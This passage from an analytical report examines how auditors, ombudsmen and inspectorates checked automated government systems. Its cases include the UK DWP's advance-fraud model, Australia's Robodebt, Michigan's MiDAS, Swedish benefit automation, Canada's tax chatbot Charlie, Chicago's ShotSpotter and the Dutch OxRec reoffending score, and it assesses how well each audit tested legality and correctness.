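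These are good arguments for checking some requests and not others, and a day's delay is a much smaller harm than a Rotterdam welfare recipient could suffer. But the median shows only that at least half of these people waited no more than a day. Some may have waited much longer for money they needed for food or rent. The median also excludes honest claimants whom caseworkers refused, because the department counts those cases as successes.

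Caroline Selman, a researcher at the Public Law Project, replied that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. The department had justified the tool partly by the size of the fraud problem and partly by the tool's effectiveness, and about 2,300 refusals a year is a small number compared with 1.4 million advances. Her concern is reasonable, though a cheap model that flags few people could still be worthwhile. To show that this one is worthwhile, the department would have to publish its cost and the number of people it flagged.

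Selman also objected to the secrecy. The department's entry in the register of algorithms, published in December 2025, withholds information in 17 fields on the grounds that it could help fraudsters. Details of the model's inputs might help them, but it is harder to see how the data-sharing agreements would. People can appeal when a freedom of information request is refused. Selman pointed out that departments risk "marking their own homework" on the register because nobody can appeal against what they withhold there.

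The auditors did not raise these objections. The main report, the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), makes no recommendation on bias testing. It warns in general terms that the department should manage the risk of harm to claimants, and recommends that the department build on its use of data analytics if this is cost-effective. The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, called the use of machine learning encouraging, according to Civil Service World's *Digital and data challenges could hamper DWP's fraud strategy, NAO warns*. He later told Trendall's publication that the case showed why departments had to be open about such tools if they wanted the public's trust.

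### New assurances in 2026

The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in Britain after Brexit, looked into claims that the model discriminated by nationality. Its staff visited the department and saw classified information. In its August 2026 report, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, the authority said it was satisfied that the model does not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. It took no further action.

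The model does not use nationality, but it still flags non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, presumably because other details of a claim act as proxies. The authority nevertheless concluded that EU citizens were at no greater risk of disadvantage. They may fare better than other foreign nationals, but the published figures do not separate the two groups. The authority was also reassured by the National Audit Office's work on the accounts, to which the department had referred it. The auditors based their 2023 account of the model on the department's own documents and statements, so it added less independent evidence than the authority might have supposed.

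In July 2026, the department wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, and the committee published the letter in September (Department for Work and Pensions (2026)). The following month, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals had been upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The department answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally correct, because the model sends requests to caseworkers, who decide whether to refer them to investigators. But the department gave Spencer no figures, not even the age figures it had published a year earlier.

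The department is now testing a model for a much larger task, choosing which existing Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions. These reviews had already saved an estimated £581 million by March 2025, over a hundred times as much as the advances model. They also require more of claimants. The National Audit Office reported in 2023 that claimants had 14 days to send in evidence and then usually had a telephone interview of about 90 minutes. It also reported that the department could suspend payments to claimants who did not respond.

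A better way of choosing claims could spare many people this. In early 2023, the reviews found something wrong in around 30% of cases, about as often as random checks did. The department had completed 1.15 million reviews by March 2025, so it should have enough results to compare the new model's hit rates by age before launch. Comparisons by race or disability will again depend on how many claimants have answered the optional questions.

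## Automated benefit decisions in Australia, Michigan and Sweden

The British model only chose which requests a caseworker would review. In Australia, Michigan and Sweden, governments let computers decide whether someone owed money, had committed fraud or was entitled to a benefit. All three systems are rule-based, so an auditor can in principle compare their rules with the law. Public overseers examined all three, but the Australian and Michigan reports did not establish that the decisions were unlawful or mostly wrong.

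One reason is that overseers can examine different things. They can look at controls, such as whether an agency tests its software and follows up complaints. They can examine legality by comparing the rule in the software with the law. Or they can check correctness by reviewing whether individual decisions were right. A system that does well on one of these may still do badly on the others. For example, a carefully tested program can reliably apply an unlawful rule, and even a program that follows the law will make wrong decisions if it uses an out-of-date income figure.

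### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law bases each fortnight's income support on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office normally has only a yearly total from each employer. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had been comparing the two sets of figures since 2004. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017), the comparison produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the riskiest 20,000. They asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, wrote to the employer.

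In 2016, the department automated most of this work in a system that became known as Robodebt. The department expected to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17. Its staff no longer wrote to employers, and it instead asked people to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If people did not reply, or accounted for only part of the money, the system spread whatever was unaccounted for evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt.

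Take an invented case. A casual worker is on one employer's books all year. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and has no shifts in the other 13, when she claims a benefit and correctly reports no income. The system averages her pay:

13 × 2,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 per fortnight

It therefore assumes that she earned $1,000 in each fortnight when she had no work. Suppose she may earn $200 before her benefit falls, and then loses 50 cents for every further dollar:

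Supposed overpayment per fortnight: (1,000 − 200) × 0.5 = 400

Supposed debt: 400 × 13 = 5,200

She owes nothing. The department could also add a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the bill to $5,720.

The tax office's figures in this example are all correct, so a person who checks the yearly total and confirms it still gets the debt. This happened to a security guard whom the Ombudsman calls Mr S. He told investigators that he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He accepted the yearly figure online and received a debt of $3,777.43, which the department cut to zero after he supplied more detail. Averaging does not harm people with steady pay, and the Ombudsman found that it helped some people.

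### What the Ombudsman examined

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, received 241 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and January 2017. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, investigated on his own initiative and reported in April. His staff followed up individual complaints, read the department's documents, met its staff and spoke to community groups. They also consulted other oversight bodies, including the Australian National Audit Office. They did not recalculate a sample of debts.

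The report describes well how the department treated people. The early letters left out the compliance helpline's number and did not make clear that averaging could increase a debt. Some people had to find evidence of their pay from six or seven years earlier, although the tax office requires people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two years. The Ombudsman called this unreasonable, and the department improved the letters and the website.

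The Ombudsman was satisfied that the debts were correct "based on the information which is available to DHS". That information was incomplete, because the department had stopped asking employers for the details that would have exposed many of the mistakes.

The Ombudsman also rejected press reports of a 20% error rate. About 20% of the people the department contacted turned out to have no debt once they explained the discrepancy, and the Ombudsman found this reassuring because the share had been similar under the manual process. But the comparison provides little information about the other 80%, because staff using the manual process normally obtained actual pay records before raising a debt, while the 80% under Robodebt included people who had never replied.

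Many people probably did not supply their own figures. In a 2015 pilot, only 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figures. If the full system worked the same way, at most one person in five supplied other figures before the department calculated a debt.

Five debts listed in the report totalled $16,211 and fell to $1,210 after reassessment. People with wrong debts are more likely to complain, so these five cases cannot show how common such errors were. The Ombudsman asked whether the department had modelled how many debts were too high or too low, and it had not. He suggested that the department test a sizeable sample, including people who had not replied to the first letter.

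This was the right test, but the eight formal recommendations did not explicitly include it. The last was for "a comprehensive evaluation" and more thought about the risk of recovering too much. The department agreed to all eight. Two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" in carrying them out, although the department was still averaging incomes.

### The question of legality

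Averaging was inaccurate, but its more basic fault was that a yearly average does not prove an overpayment when a person's entitlement depends on what they earned in a particular fortnight. The Ombudsman's report explains the fortnightly test. It also quotes departmental guidelines that allowed averaging only after staff had tried every other means of finding the actual income, and that warned staff they needed evidence of "a legally recoverable debt". But the report does not address whether a debt based on an average was lawful. The Ombudsman does raise a legal doubt about the automatic 10% fee, which he leaves to the courts.

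The Ombudsman also wrote that the system's rules "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". He was discussing whether the software could handle items such as leave pay and allowances, but readers could easily take the sentence as a verdict on the whole scheme. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) summarises the 2017 report as finding that the system was consistent with the legislation.

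The department had paused the system in January 2017 and resumed it after the report. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging broke social security law, and the system stopped shortly afterwards. According to The New Daily (2023), the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each.

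A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that averaging did not follow the Social Security Act's method of calculating income and often gave wrong results. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "neither fair nor legal".

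The Royal Commission also severely criticised the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. According to The Canberra Times, it concluded that the investigation gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" and did "more harm than good" because the scheme's supporters could use it to deflect criticism. Glenn had taken none of the steps available to settle whether the scheme was legal. A draft of his report discussed legality, but he left that text out of the published version.

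But officials had also misled the Ombudsman. In 2014, lawyers had advised the Department of Social Services, the ministry in charge of benefits policy, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official there, did not mention this advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff in January 2017. The Ombudsman later received the 2014 advice, along with newer advice that the Royal Commission considered incorrect. Officials also told him, falsely, that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal because they had since changed how they would use averaging. The ministry withheld its 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that this was untrue.

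In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

The deception explains only part of the Ombudsman's failure. His office had a legal opinion that cast doubt on the scheme, and the people who explained that opinion to his office had an interest in dismissing it. He could have insisted on seeing the lawyers' instructions, or published the draft text and said that the question was open.

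Other safeguards had also failed to stop the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the roles of government lawyers, the appeals tribunal and the information commissioner, as well as the Ombudsman. It recommended setting up a body with the power to monitor automated decision-making, The Standard reported.

### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's system went further than Australia's by accusing people of fraud. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017) lists the system's main tasks as collecting taxes from employers and paying unemployment benefits.

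MiDAS also decided whether those people had committed fraud. The Michigan AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, complained in *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home* that the system did so without any human oversight and sent its messages to obscure online accounts, often six months or more after the event. Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020), published in a union newspaper, puts the number of people falsely accused between 2013 and 2015 at up to 40,000.

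The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and found that most were wrong. This result comes from the agency's review, not from the two audits that the state's Auditor General published in 2016.

The first, in February, was a performance audit of MiDAS. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported the audit's figures on appeals. The number of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. In cases that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time. The agency said it generally agreed with the audit's findings and had already begun to act on them.

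The 21% can't be read as the system's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and the figure excludes fraud cases. But when an agency loses this often, someone should check its decisions directly. Comparing a random sample of 100 fraud findings with the claimants' files would estimate the error rate to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a system that makes occasional mistakes from one that is usually wrong.

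In April, the Auditor General published a second audit, on how the agency dealt with claimants. The auditors found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud (FOX 17, 2016). As in Australia, better letters would help innocent people defend themselves but would not stop the system from accusing them. The agency had said in autumn 2015 that employees would start to double-check the system's findings. In a 2020 follow-up to the second audit, the auditors examined more than 311,000 phone calls to the agency and found problems with how it handled them.

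In a later audit of the agency's fraud investigations, Michigan's auditors did check whether decisions were correct. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, they found that the agency had set penalties too low in about half of cases and might have missed $840 million as a result. In 84% of a sample of 25 cases, it had failed to impose the penalty or got the amount wrong. The auditors traced the problem to incorrect programming. An auditor can detect such mistakes by reapplying the written rule and comparing the amounts, but this does not show whether the person had committed fraud, which MiDAS had often got wrong.

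### Parental benefit in Sweden

Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen, examined whether automated decisions had made agencies more efficient without weakening people's legal protection. It surveyed 14 agencies, and 13 replied. According to the audit's English summary, *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), these 13 made 148 million decisions about people and companies in 2019, of which 121 million were fully automated. None of the agencies used AI to make the decisions. The transport agency was the first to automate any, in the 1970s.

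Riksrevisionen's full report, *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), also examines three processes in detail: parental benefit, personal income tax and learner's permits for drivers. The auditors interviewed staff, read internal risk analyses and collected figures on cost and speed. They excluded IT security and whether agencies had the legal authority to automate decisions. They did not check a sample of decisions themselves.

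In Sweden, parental benefit goes to parents who stay at home with a child. The Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, automated it in January 2014. The software checks, among other things, the parent's income, whether the parent is entitled to the benefit for that child, and whether they already receive another benefit for the same days. If everything is in order, it approves the payment. Otherwise, the case goes to an official, and only an official can refuse a claim.

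This design is better for applicants than Robodebt or MiDAS. When the Swedish software lacks the information to approve a claim, a person reviews the claim, whereas Robodebt treated missing information as grounds for a debt.

Between 2013 and 2019, the cost of administering parental benefit fell by 23%, even though the number of decisions grew. The cost per decision fell from 269 to 197 kronor after automation. The share of applicants who got a decision within 30 days rose from 88% to 94%. By 2019, the software was deciding 56% of cases on its own, twice the share in its first year.

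The auditors could attribute savings to automation in only one of the three processes, parental benefit. The cost of handling personal tax returns had halved since 2012, but the tax agency had automated that process in the 1980s. It had since moved staff to company tax and changed its internal accounting. For learner's permits, nobody had comparable figures from before automation.

### Errors that the Swedish agencies did not count

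The auditors were much less satisfied with how the agencies looked for mistakes. In 2016, Försäkringskassan checked 1,000 randomly chosen parental benefit cases and found errors in 10% of them, affecting 2% of the days it had paid for. The errors came from wrong information that parents had given, some by accident and some on purpose. A well-known risk was that parents claimed the benefit for days they worked.

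The agency had planned extra checks since it automated the benefit, but six years later it had not introduced any permanently. In September 2019, it began checking another 10,000 random cases and expected to finish by April 2020. It had still not finished in October 2020.

At all three agencies, checks on past automated decisions were missing or incomplete. Until June 2020, Försäkringskassan included these decisions in its regular review of payments. It then removed them so that reviewers could concentrate on officials' mistakes, and planned separate checks that did not yet exist when the auditors finished their work. The transport agency stopped sampling fully automated permits in 2018 because it had never found an error in them. The tax agency checked a sample of returns but left out those that people had approved without changes.

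All three agencies told the auditors that they had found no programming errors in these processes. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the agencies checked so little. The survey gives more reason for concern, since 12 of the 13 agencies had discovered wrong automated decisions. Members of the public and caseworkers revealed these errors almost as often as the agencies' own follow-up did.

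Human review offered limited protection against errors. When the software passes a parental benefit case to an official, the official is supposed to deal only with the problem it has identified. Officials who suspect another error are told to leave it and rely on the software to send the case back. The auditors noted that this makes treatment more uniform, but it also means that an experienced official may see a mistake and let it through.

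Riksrevisionen recommended that all three agencies follow up their automated decisions to check that they were correct. It was right that this follow-up was lacking, although the only error rate it could report for parental benefit came from the agency's own study.

It also recommended that Försäkringskassan continue its work on checks based on risk profiles. It described the checks on the benefit for parents of sick children as more developed because they already used such profiles. Citing an interview with the agency, it reported that risk profiling in other benefits was not meant to separate people by personal characteristics. But two years earlier, the Inspectorate for Social Security had concluded that the agency's fraud profiling did not ensure equal treatment.

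The Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions*, published in June 2026, examines Försäkringskassan's decisions on the income figure that determines how much people receive in parental benefit, sick pay and several other benefits. The agency makes about nine million such decisions a year. Most match the person's real income, but the report estimates that people receive too little in around 40,000 cases a year. Many applicants confirm an out-of-date income figure, and the agency does little to check it. The agency's 2016 study would probably have missed these cases because it counted days the agency should not have paid for, not days it had underpaid.

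## A tax chatbot, gunshot detectors and a reoffending score checked against the facts

An overseer needs an independent source to check whether a system's output is right. Canada's overseer compared a tax chatbot's answers with tax law, Chicago's compared gunshot detector alerts with police records, which may show whether officers found signs of a shooting, and the Netherlands' compared a reoffending score with its published formula. They found problems that a review of policies and procedures would probably have missed.

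### Six questions for Charlie

The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays benefits, has a chatbot called Charlie on its website. Charlie answers general questions and cannot access anyone's account. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), a Canadian Press story, describes the version that auditors tested as rule-based, not generative.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, as a small part of its audit of the agency's telephone service, *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). Auditors asked Charlie six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes, and it answered two accurately. Other AI chatbots, publicly available online, answered five of the six accurately, but the auditors did not name them and gave them only a single combined score.

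Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, explained part of the result to a parliamentary committee. She said the agency had given Charlie only general information about personal income tax, so it struggled with questions about business taxes (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts*). Only two of the six questions were about individual taxes, so Charlie may have answered everything within its range correctly, but the auditors did not publish its results by subject.

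They also did not separate wrong answers from unhelpful ones. A wrong deadline stated as fact could lead to a penalty, while a reply that the chatbot has no information on business taxes only wastes a minute of the user's time.

Six questions are too few to measure how often a chatbot is right. Suppose Charlie had an even chance of getting each question right. There are 64 possible sequences of right and wrong answers to six questions, and 22 of them contain two right answers or fewer:

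22 ÷ 64 = 34%

A chatbot that is right half the time would do at least as badly as Charlie did in about one test out of three. By a standard statistical method, Charlie's result is compatible with a true accuracy between about 4% and 78%, and the other chatbots' result with one between 36% and almost 100%. The gap between them could also be luck. If the seven correct answers had been spread at random among the 12 given, Charlie would have got two or fewer about one time in eight.

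These calculations also assume the questions were a random sample of what people ask, but the auditors chose them. A hundred questions from Charlie's logs would have given a much better estimate. Still, the small test did show that Charlie failed to answer four tax questions accurately, and that free alternatives could answer most of the same questions.

### How the human agents did

The auditors tested the agency's staff much more thoroughly. Between February and May 2025 they made 167 calls, asking up to five general questions whose answers they could check. They also assessed 153 recordings of real calls, 51 on each subject. The table shows how often the agents' answers were accurate.

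| Subject | General questions, auditors' calls | General questions, recorded calls | Questions about the caller's account, recorded calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Hogan told the committee that Charlie's 33% was better than what people could expect if they phoned with general questions. On these figures, that is true only for individual taxes, since agents correctly answered more than half of the auditors' questions on benefits and business taxes. The auditors also did not report whether the chatbot and the agents faced the same questions, which a fair comparison would require.

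Agents did better in the recorded calls than in the auditors' test calls, perhaps because the auditors asked harder questions than most callers do. But only about a fifth of the calls that agents answer are general enquiries, so the recordings probably included no more than about ten such calls on each subject. The two methods complement each other because auditors know the right answers to their test questions in advance, while recordings show what people really want to know.

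Since 2019, the agency had reported that its agents scored more than 87% for accuracy and call quality, based on evaluators who listened to recordings. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada checked 51 of these evaluations. The evaluators had rated every business tax call in that sample as accurate and complete, but the auditors found that only 90% were accurate and 50% complete. In one case, an evaluator had assessed only one of an agent's answers and marked the call as accurate, although the other answers were wrong. The auditors also found that when evaluators noticed a mistake, nobody contacted the caller to correct it.

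Agents had little incentive to take time over an answer. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of their performance score, while keeping to their schedule and handling calls quickly made up 45%. Ontario gave accuracy even less weight, 4%, when it chose its AI medical note-takers.

### A new Charlie

The auditors recommended that the agency give accuracy more weight and improve its evaluations, and the agency agreed. They made no recommendation about Charlie. When Anthony Housefather, an MP on the committee, asked whether the agency should expand the chatbot or scrap it, Hogan said that was for management to decide.

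The Canada Revenue Agency was already moving to generative AI. It announced in *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a briefing for an October hearing, that its generative chatbot would soon cover more than 18,000 pages of its website, up from 6,000. AI experts told the Canadian Press that turning to AI was risky when the agency's own staff struggled to give accurate information.

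The news aggregator Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers* reports that the agency had spent more than $18 million on Charlie since 2018–19, mostly on salaries, and upgraded it in November after pre-release tests showed about 90% accuracy. The audit result therefore applies to a version that the agency replaced within weeks of the audit's publication. The 90% figure comes from the agency's own tests, and the high ratings it gave its telephone agents are a good reason to have someone else repeat those tests.

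### How a gunshot alert comes about

ShotSpotter is a commercial system for detecting gunfire. A city installs microphones on rooftops and street lights in selected neighbourhoods. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a microphone 340 metres further from a shot picks it up one second later. Software uses the differences in arrival time at several microphones to calculate where the sound came from. It also estimates whether the sound was gunfire or something else, such as a firework or a backfiring car. An employee of the company then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police.

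A gunshot detector's alert gives the measured location of a bang and a judgement about what caused it. Officers who respond may find a victim, a witness or spent cartridge cases, or nothing.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General compared every gunshot alert from January 2020 to May 2021 with what the police had recorded, using data from the police department and the city's emergency management office. It also looked for stops that officers had made in response to an alert.

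There were 50,176 alerts in those 17 months, almost 100 a day. According to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*, 9.1% of them led to evidence of a gun-related offence. Records indicated that 1,056 alerts, about 2%, led directly to an investigatory stop, in which officers briefly detain someone on suspicion of a crime.

PBS's *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system* reports that about 4,500 alerts were linked to evidence of gun crime. Chicago's inspector general concluded that the police data "does not support a conclusion that ShotSpotter is an effective tool" for developing such evidence. The inspector general issued no recommendations with these findings.

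In 2024, New York City's Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, made a similar comparison and also found that police had confirmed fewer than half of ShotSpotter alerts as shootings.

### What it means when the police find nothing

The company maintains that its system is 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). The 9.1% figure does not necessarily contradict this, because police may have no record of shots that were fired. The shooter may have left before they arrived. Officers can easily miss a few cartridge cases on a dark street, and revolvers do not eject any. Officers may also find evidence but file it without linking it to the alert.

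A gunshot detector's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how unresolved alerts are counted. In an invented example, police respond to 100 alerts. They find evidence of a shooting at nine, establish that three were fireworks, and find nothing either way at the other 88. The system is 9% accurate if the 88 are counted as false alarms and 97% accurate if they are counted as real shots. Anyone who quotes an accuracy figure for such a system should explain how they treated the unresolved alerts.

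The Chicago police could have narrowed this range by keeping better records. According to PBS, the inspector general warned that if the department had information showing that ShotSpotter was useful, its record-keeping was "obstructing a meaningful analysis". So the 9.1% is better read as a rough minimum for the share of alerts that were real shootings than as an estimate of how well the microphones work.

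It is much stronger evidence of what the city got for its money. Whether or not someone had fired, officers responded to more than 45,000 alerts without recording evidence of a gun crime, and they were unavailable for other calls while they did so. The Hill also reports criticism that the alerts served to justify excessive policing in the mostly Black and brown communities where the city had installed the system. Because alerts come only from places with microphones, any false alarms send officers to the same neighbourhoods repeatedly.

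Police records of alerts also cannot show which shots the system missed. To find those, a city could have officers safely fire guns at times and places unknown to the company and count how many shots produce an alert. It could also compare the alerts with residents' emergency calls about gunfire. If officers find evidence after 9% of those calls, the same rate as for alerts, the microphones are about as reliable as residents' reports, but if the rate for calls is 30%, the city should question the value of the extra alerts.

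### OxRec, a score for reoffending

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on people suspected or convicted of a crime. They assess, among other things, how likely a person is to reoffend and which conditions, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places, could reduce that risk. Since 2018 they have used a risk-scoring model called OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) in about 44,000 cases a year. The court makes the final decision.

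Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec in 2016 from data on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch version uses 13 characteristics, including age, sex, income, neighbourhood and drug misuse. Each adds to or subtracts from a score. In the score for violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. A formula turns the total into a percentage, such as a 36% chance of reoffending within two years.

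The officer sees this percentage and a risk category. For reoffending of any kind, below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and above 50% is high. For violent reoffending, the cutoffs are 10% and 30%.

### Checking the code against the formula

The Oxford researchers had published the formulas and weights, so anyone with access to the probation service's software could check whether it followed them. The justice ministry's inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) did so in its first investigation of algorithms, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), published in February 2026. Inspectors compared the source code and design documents with the scientific papers and found three mistakes, all of which had been there since 2018, according to the version history.

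The most serious error was that the programmers had swapped OxRec's two formulas, one for people in detention and one for everyone else. This made the estimated risk too low for detainees and too high for the others.

The software also classified people detained for less than six months as not detained. Because of the swap, it then applied the formula for detainees to them, which was the right one. The two mistakes cancelled out for this group, so correcting only the swap would have moved these people to the wrong formula.

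The third mistake was in the weight given to drug misuse when predicting reoffending of any kind. The software used 0.512 instead of the published value of 0.571. In a model of this type, a weight of 0.571 raises the estimated rate of reoffending by 77%, and one of 0.512 raises it by 67%, so the software underestimated the risk for people who misuse drugs.

### A Swedish model for Dutch suspects

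OxRec would have been a doubtful fit for the Dutch probation service even with perfect code. Its weights come from data on Swedish prisoners from more than 15 years ago, and the service applies them to Dutch people who may never have been imprisoned or even convicted.

Before adopting OxRec, the service had asked the Oxford researchers to test it on 15,401 Dutch people. They found that it greatly overestimated reoffending, so they lowered everyone's predictions by a constant factor. This corrected the average but left the Swedish weights in place. OxRec was also worse at distinguishing people who reoffended from those who did not. When one person was picked at random from each group, it gave the reoffender the higher score 68% of the time in the Dutch test, compared with 75% for the Swedish model and 50% by chance.

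The Dutch probation service also defines 11 of the 13 characteristics differently from the Swedish data, and a weight is only valid for the definition used to calculate it. In the Swedish data, for example, someone had a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. The Dutch service also counts volunteer work and caring for one's children.

The service also left out two of the original characteristics. It dropped migration background because treating people differently by ethnicity would violate the constitution. Everyone instead receives 30.75% of the weight for migrants, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners. It dropped severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch test had no data on it. The software assumes that nobody has such an illness, so it underestimates the risk for those who do. The inspectors accepted that there can be good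 reasons to omit a characteristic, but said the developers then need to recalculate all the other weights from data.

### Which way the errors ran

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors generated all 2.9 million possible combinations of characteristics and calculated the risk for each with both the probation service's version and the original. The table shows how often the service's version put a combination in the right category.

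| Risk category | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For reoffending of any kind, the estimate was too low in 75% of the combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points. Some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. The errors for violent reoffending were smaller because the two swapped formulas differ less.

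The 21% is a share of possible combinations, each counted once however rare it is in practice, so a 60-year-old married woman with a long prison sentence counts as much as a young single man with a short one. Both the press and the inspectorate described the results too loosely. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported that the system was wrong 20% of the time, and Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) referred to about a quarter of the recommendations.

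A full list of combinations probably also exaggerates how often OxRec's estimates were too low. About half of the combinations describe someone with a severe mental illness, which is surely a far higher share than among the people probation officers meet, and OxRec underestimates the risk for people with such an illness.

Part of the 21% also comes from comparing the Dutch version with an original that includes migration background, which the service could not lawfully have used. The inspectors compared the software with a formula and established that OxRec did not calculate what its developers intended. They did not compare its results with what people went on to do, so they did not establish how many people it wrongly labelled as likely or unlikely to reoffend.

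### Why nobody noticed for seven years

The swapped formulas still produced believable percentages. The probation officers could not see the weights or tell what had driven a score. They also often do not learn whether someone they assessed has reoffended, so they could not notice that the predictions were inaccurate.

The Dutch test before launch could not have caught the swap either, because it examined the researchers' model and not the software that officers would use. The swap would have shown up if someone had used the published paper to calculate the risk by hand for a few invented people, some in detention and some not, and compared the results with those on the screen. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the service had too few software tests to detect the mistakes.

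No one validated OxRec again after 2018, although the Dutch probation service had years of data it could have used to retrain the model. None of the three organisations that jointly run the service had put one person or committee in charge of the algorithms.

The inspectors also examined three questionnaires for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Each questionnaire simply adds up points. Here the software was correct, but two of the questionnaires had never been validated on a Dutch population, and the third had been validated only with data from 1995 to 2002. Checking whether the code is correct reveals little about whether the model is suitable, and vice versa.

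### How much the officers relied on it

The probation service describes OxRec as a mirror for the officer's own judgement. Officers may depart from the score if they give reasons. In 2023 and 2024, their final assessment matched the score in 78% of cases. This does not prove they followed it, since a good officer's assessment would often match a good model's score anyway.

But the service encouraged them to take it seriously. A training podcast told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who disagreed with a low score could check whether it was within one or two points of medium. Average errors were around five points, so a gap that small meant very little. The software showed officers the OxRec result just before asking for their own conclusion, and the inspectors feared this would pull their conclusion towards the score.

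The inspectors also found 97 published court rulings that mentioned a score. All of them referred to the risk of any reoffending, for which the software's errors were larger. The real number of rulings is probably higher, because the courts publish only some of them. The inspectors did not examine how the scores influenced advice or sentences.

The inspectors found that the service had ignored the risk of discrimination, though they did not measure discrimination either. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck had warned that the neighbourhood score could be a proxy for ethnicity. The service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood changed the result by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. Such a small effect is a better reason to drop the neighbourhood score than to keep it. The inspectors considered income a likely proxy as well, and concluded that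 the service had not met the strict legal conditions for using either.

### The probation service's reply

The inspectors told the service their first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. The inspectors had thought it logical to suspend the model if the service could not fix all the mistakes quickly, but the service had told them that a suspension would seriously disrupt its work.

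The state secretary announced the pause in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), explaining that it had needed careful preparation. Officers still assess the risk of reoffending, but a colleague, rather than OxRec, now checks their work. The service has accepted all the recommendations. It believes OxRec makes advice more consistent, so it wants to bring the model back after fully verifying the software and examining whether the model discriminates.

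DutchNews.nl reports that Jessica Westerik, the probation service's director, called the findings "very confrontational". She could not rule out that people had been released too early or received longer sentences because of the errors, but thought it very unlikely. She did not publish an analysis to support that view.

The state secretary regretted the errors but wrote that nobody could establish whether they had changed any advice, because the advice always rested on a human judgement that nobody can reconstruct. That is true of each officer's reasoning, but if the service still has the answers officers entered, it could run them through the correct formula and count how many real people received the wrong category. It could then look first at the cases where the officer agreed with a wrong score. The count would also replace the 21% with a figure for actual cases.

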